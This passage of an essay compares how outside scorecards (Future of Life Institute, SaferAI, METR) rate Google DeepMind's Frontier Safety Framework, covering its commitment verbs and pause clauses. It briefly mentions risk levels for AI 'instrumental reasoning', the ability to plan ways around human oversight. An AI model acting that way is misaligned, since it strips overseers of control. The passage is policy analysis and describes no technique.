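The post's list of changes closely matches the six that Google listed at the end of version 3.1. It leaves out changes that aren't on Google's list, such as the switch from a yearly update to a yearly review, though a short post can't cover everything. An analyst who starts from a company's own list will find mostly additions.

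Google has presented all the revisions as improvements. Google DeepMind said version 2.0 set out "stronger security protocols", although it described the security levels as recommendations in the same post. It titled its post on version 3.0 *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

### Grades and scores

Several organisations have compared Google's Framework or its wider safety practices with those of other companies. Some of their results depend much more on the Framework's wording than others do. In the table, AI Lab Watch is a scorecard run by Stein-Perlman.

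| Assessment | What it covers | Google's result | How much depends on the Framework's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | The whole company, on 37 indicators in six areas | C (2.01, where an A is 4.0) | Little, since frameworks are one area of six |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | The text of version 3.0, on 65 criteria | 20% (median 18%, highest 34%) | Nearly all, though missing content matters as well as soft verbs |
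| METR, December 2025 | Whether version 3.0 includes each of nine elements | All nine | Little, since METR doesn't grade firmness |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Safety practices in general | 20% | Little |

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence and on survey answers from the companies that responded, including Google. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

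Google received a C for its Framework too. If the experts had given the Framework an A, the company's overall score would have risen by a sixth of the two-point difference:

2.01 + (4.0 − 2.0) / 6 ≈ 2.34

That would have put Google just above OpenAI's 2.28 but well below Anthropic's 2.66, so even an excellent rewrite would have had a modest effect on the overall grade.

The overall grade is also a poor guide to whether the Framework has improved, because it covers topics from privacy to whistleblowing. Google's score rose from 1.76, a C-minus, in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.08 in the winter edition (2025), then fell slightly in the 2026 edition. For 2026, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one of them on military uses of AI. The scores alone therefore don't show that version 3.0 caused the rise or that version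 3.1 caused the fall.

The experts who commented on the Framework praised Google for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels, and the institute listed the coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as progress. The experts also criticised the lack of an audit and of a clear decision-maker, and one wrote that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the industry's retreat in its headline, so its readers got a much gloomier account than readers of the GovAI post.

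One of the experts' criticisms was that all the developers could relax their rules if competitors didn't follow similar ones. This fits Google less well, because it removed its general condition of that kind in version 3.0 and kept only narrower comparisons with rivals.

SaferAI's study depends far more on the text. Its researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, ignored model cards and published research, and gave "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will". They meant the standard to be demanding, and a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 54%.

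In 2025, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, gave a similar explanation for an earlier low score for Google. He said the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

Weak commitment language explains only part of Google's 20% score. Of the four main areas, Google scored lowest on governance, at 12%, and much of the problem there was missing content, such as an executive responsible for risk. It scored 75% for describing the security required at each threshold. That score is generous because Google only recommends those security levels, although version 3.0 gave them some weight in the company's own decisions.

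Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for the frequency of its tests because it specifies exact intervals, with a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies in the study scored 10% or less on this criterion. Version 1.0 of Google's framework contained nearly the same figures as Naver's, but stated them as aims.

Google's total hardly changed after the five losses in version 3.0. SaferAI had also given the company 20% in mid-2025, when version 2.0 was in force. The losses may have been too small to show up in a total made of 65 criteria, or gains elsewhere may have offset them. Google's score had fallen since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, but those ratings were based on all the company's public documents, so the fall doesn't show that the Framework got worse. The Future of Life Institute refers to another update of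 SaferAI's ratings in July 2026, so Google's score may no longer be 20%.

METR catalogued the policies without ranking them. It recorded which of nine elements each policy included, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and a plan for updates, and illustrated the elements with excerpts. Google was one of six companies whose policies had all nine, along with Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SaferAI's scores for these six ranged from 18% to 34%. A catalogue like METR's shows which subjects a company has addressed, but not how firmly the company has committed itself or what an earlier version of its policy promised.

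### Why readers disagree

Analysts have read the clause on pausing very differently. METR listed Google among the companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI scored Google's policy on halting at 25% or less. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel considered Google's pause commitments effectively void.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards. Version 3.0 doesn't mention pausing, though it implies that some models shouldn't be developed further. That may be enough to count in a catalogue of which elements are present, but it falls short of a clear, binding policy and is a step down from version 1.0. Still, "voided" overstates the loss, because the earlier clauses on pausing were never firm.

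Some summaries also use firmer verbs than Google did. The GovAI post's subtitle, for example, says that Google "commits to" a security level that Google recommends. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, says that the Framework "requires evaluations", where Google wrote that it intended to evaluate its models.

This habit is understandable, because a company that publicly recommends a level of security to its whole industry will probably try to reach that level itself, and one that says it intends to test its models will probably test them. But these are predictions about what Google will do, and readers need to see the framework's original verb to tell whether Google has promised to do it.

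Readers also want different things from a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes between helping a company work out how to manage new risks and letting outsiders hold the company to account. The word "may" is often honest when a framework serves the first purpose, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, but it is nearly useless for the second. The study concludes that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. Stein-Perlman's review of version 1.0 reflects both purposes, since he found the plans useful but gave little credit for them.

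Each way of grading can mislead. A reviewer who grades the verbs may reward a company that promises a lot and does little. SaferAI's researchers noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. They also found that companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may have better practices, or they may make ambitious promises because few people check whether they follow through.

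Reviewers who grade a company on which risks it covers may give it credit for discussing a risk even if it promises nothing about it. SaferAI's researchers praised Google for dividing the risk of losing control of AI into levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to plan ways around human oversight. Those levels came from the part of version 3.0 that Google called illustrative.

How a company is likely to act matters most for safety, and Mowshowitz gave it the most weight. In his 2025 review, he wrote that no framework is worth much if the people applying it want only to satisfy its technical requirements. But outsiders have the least evidence about conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it couldn't independently verify companies' claims and often couldn't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It didn't grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely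 disclose enough about it. Its experts could therefore praise the security levels Google recommends without knowing whether Google meets them.
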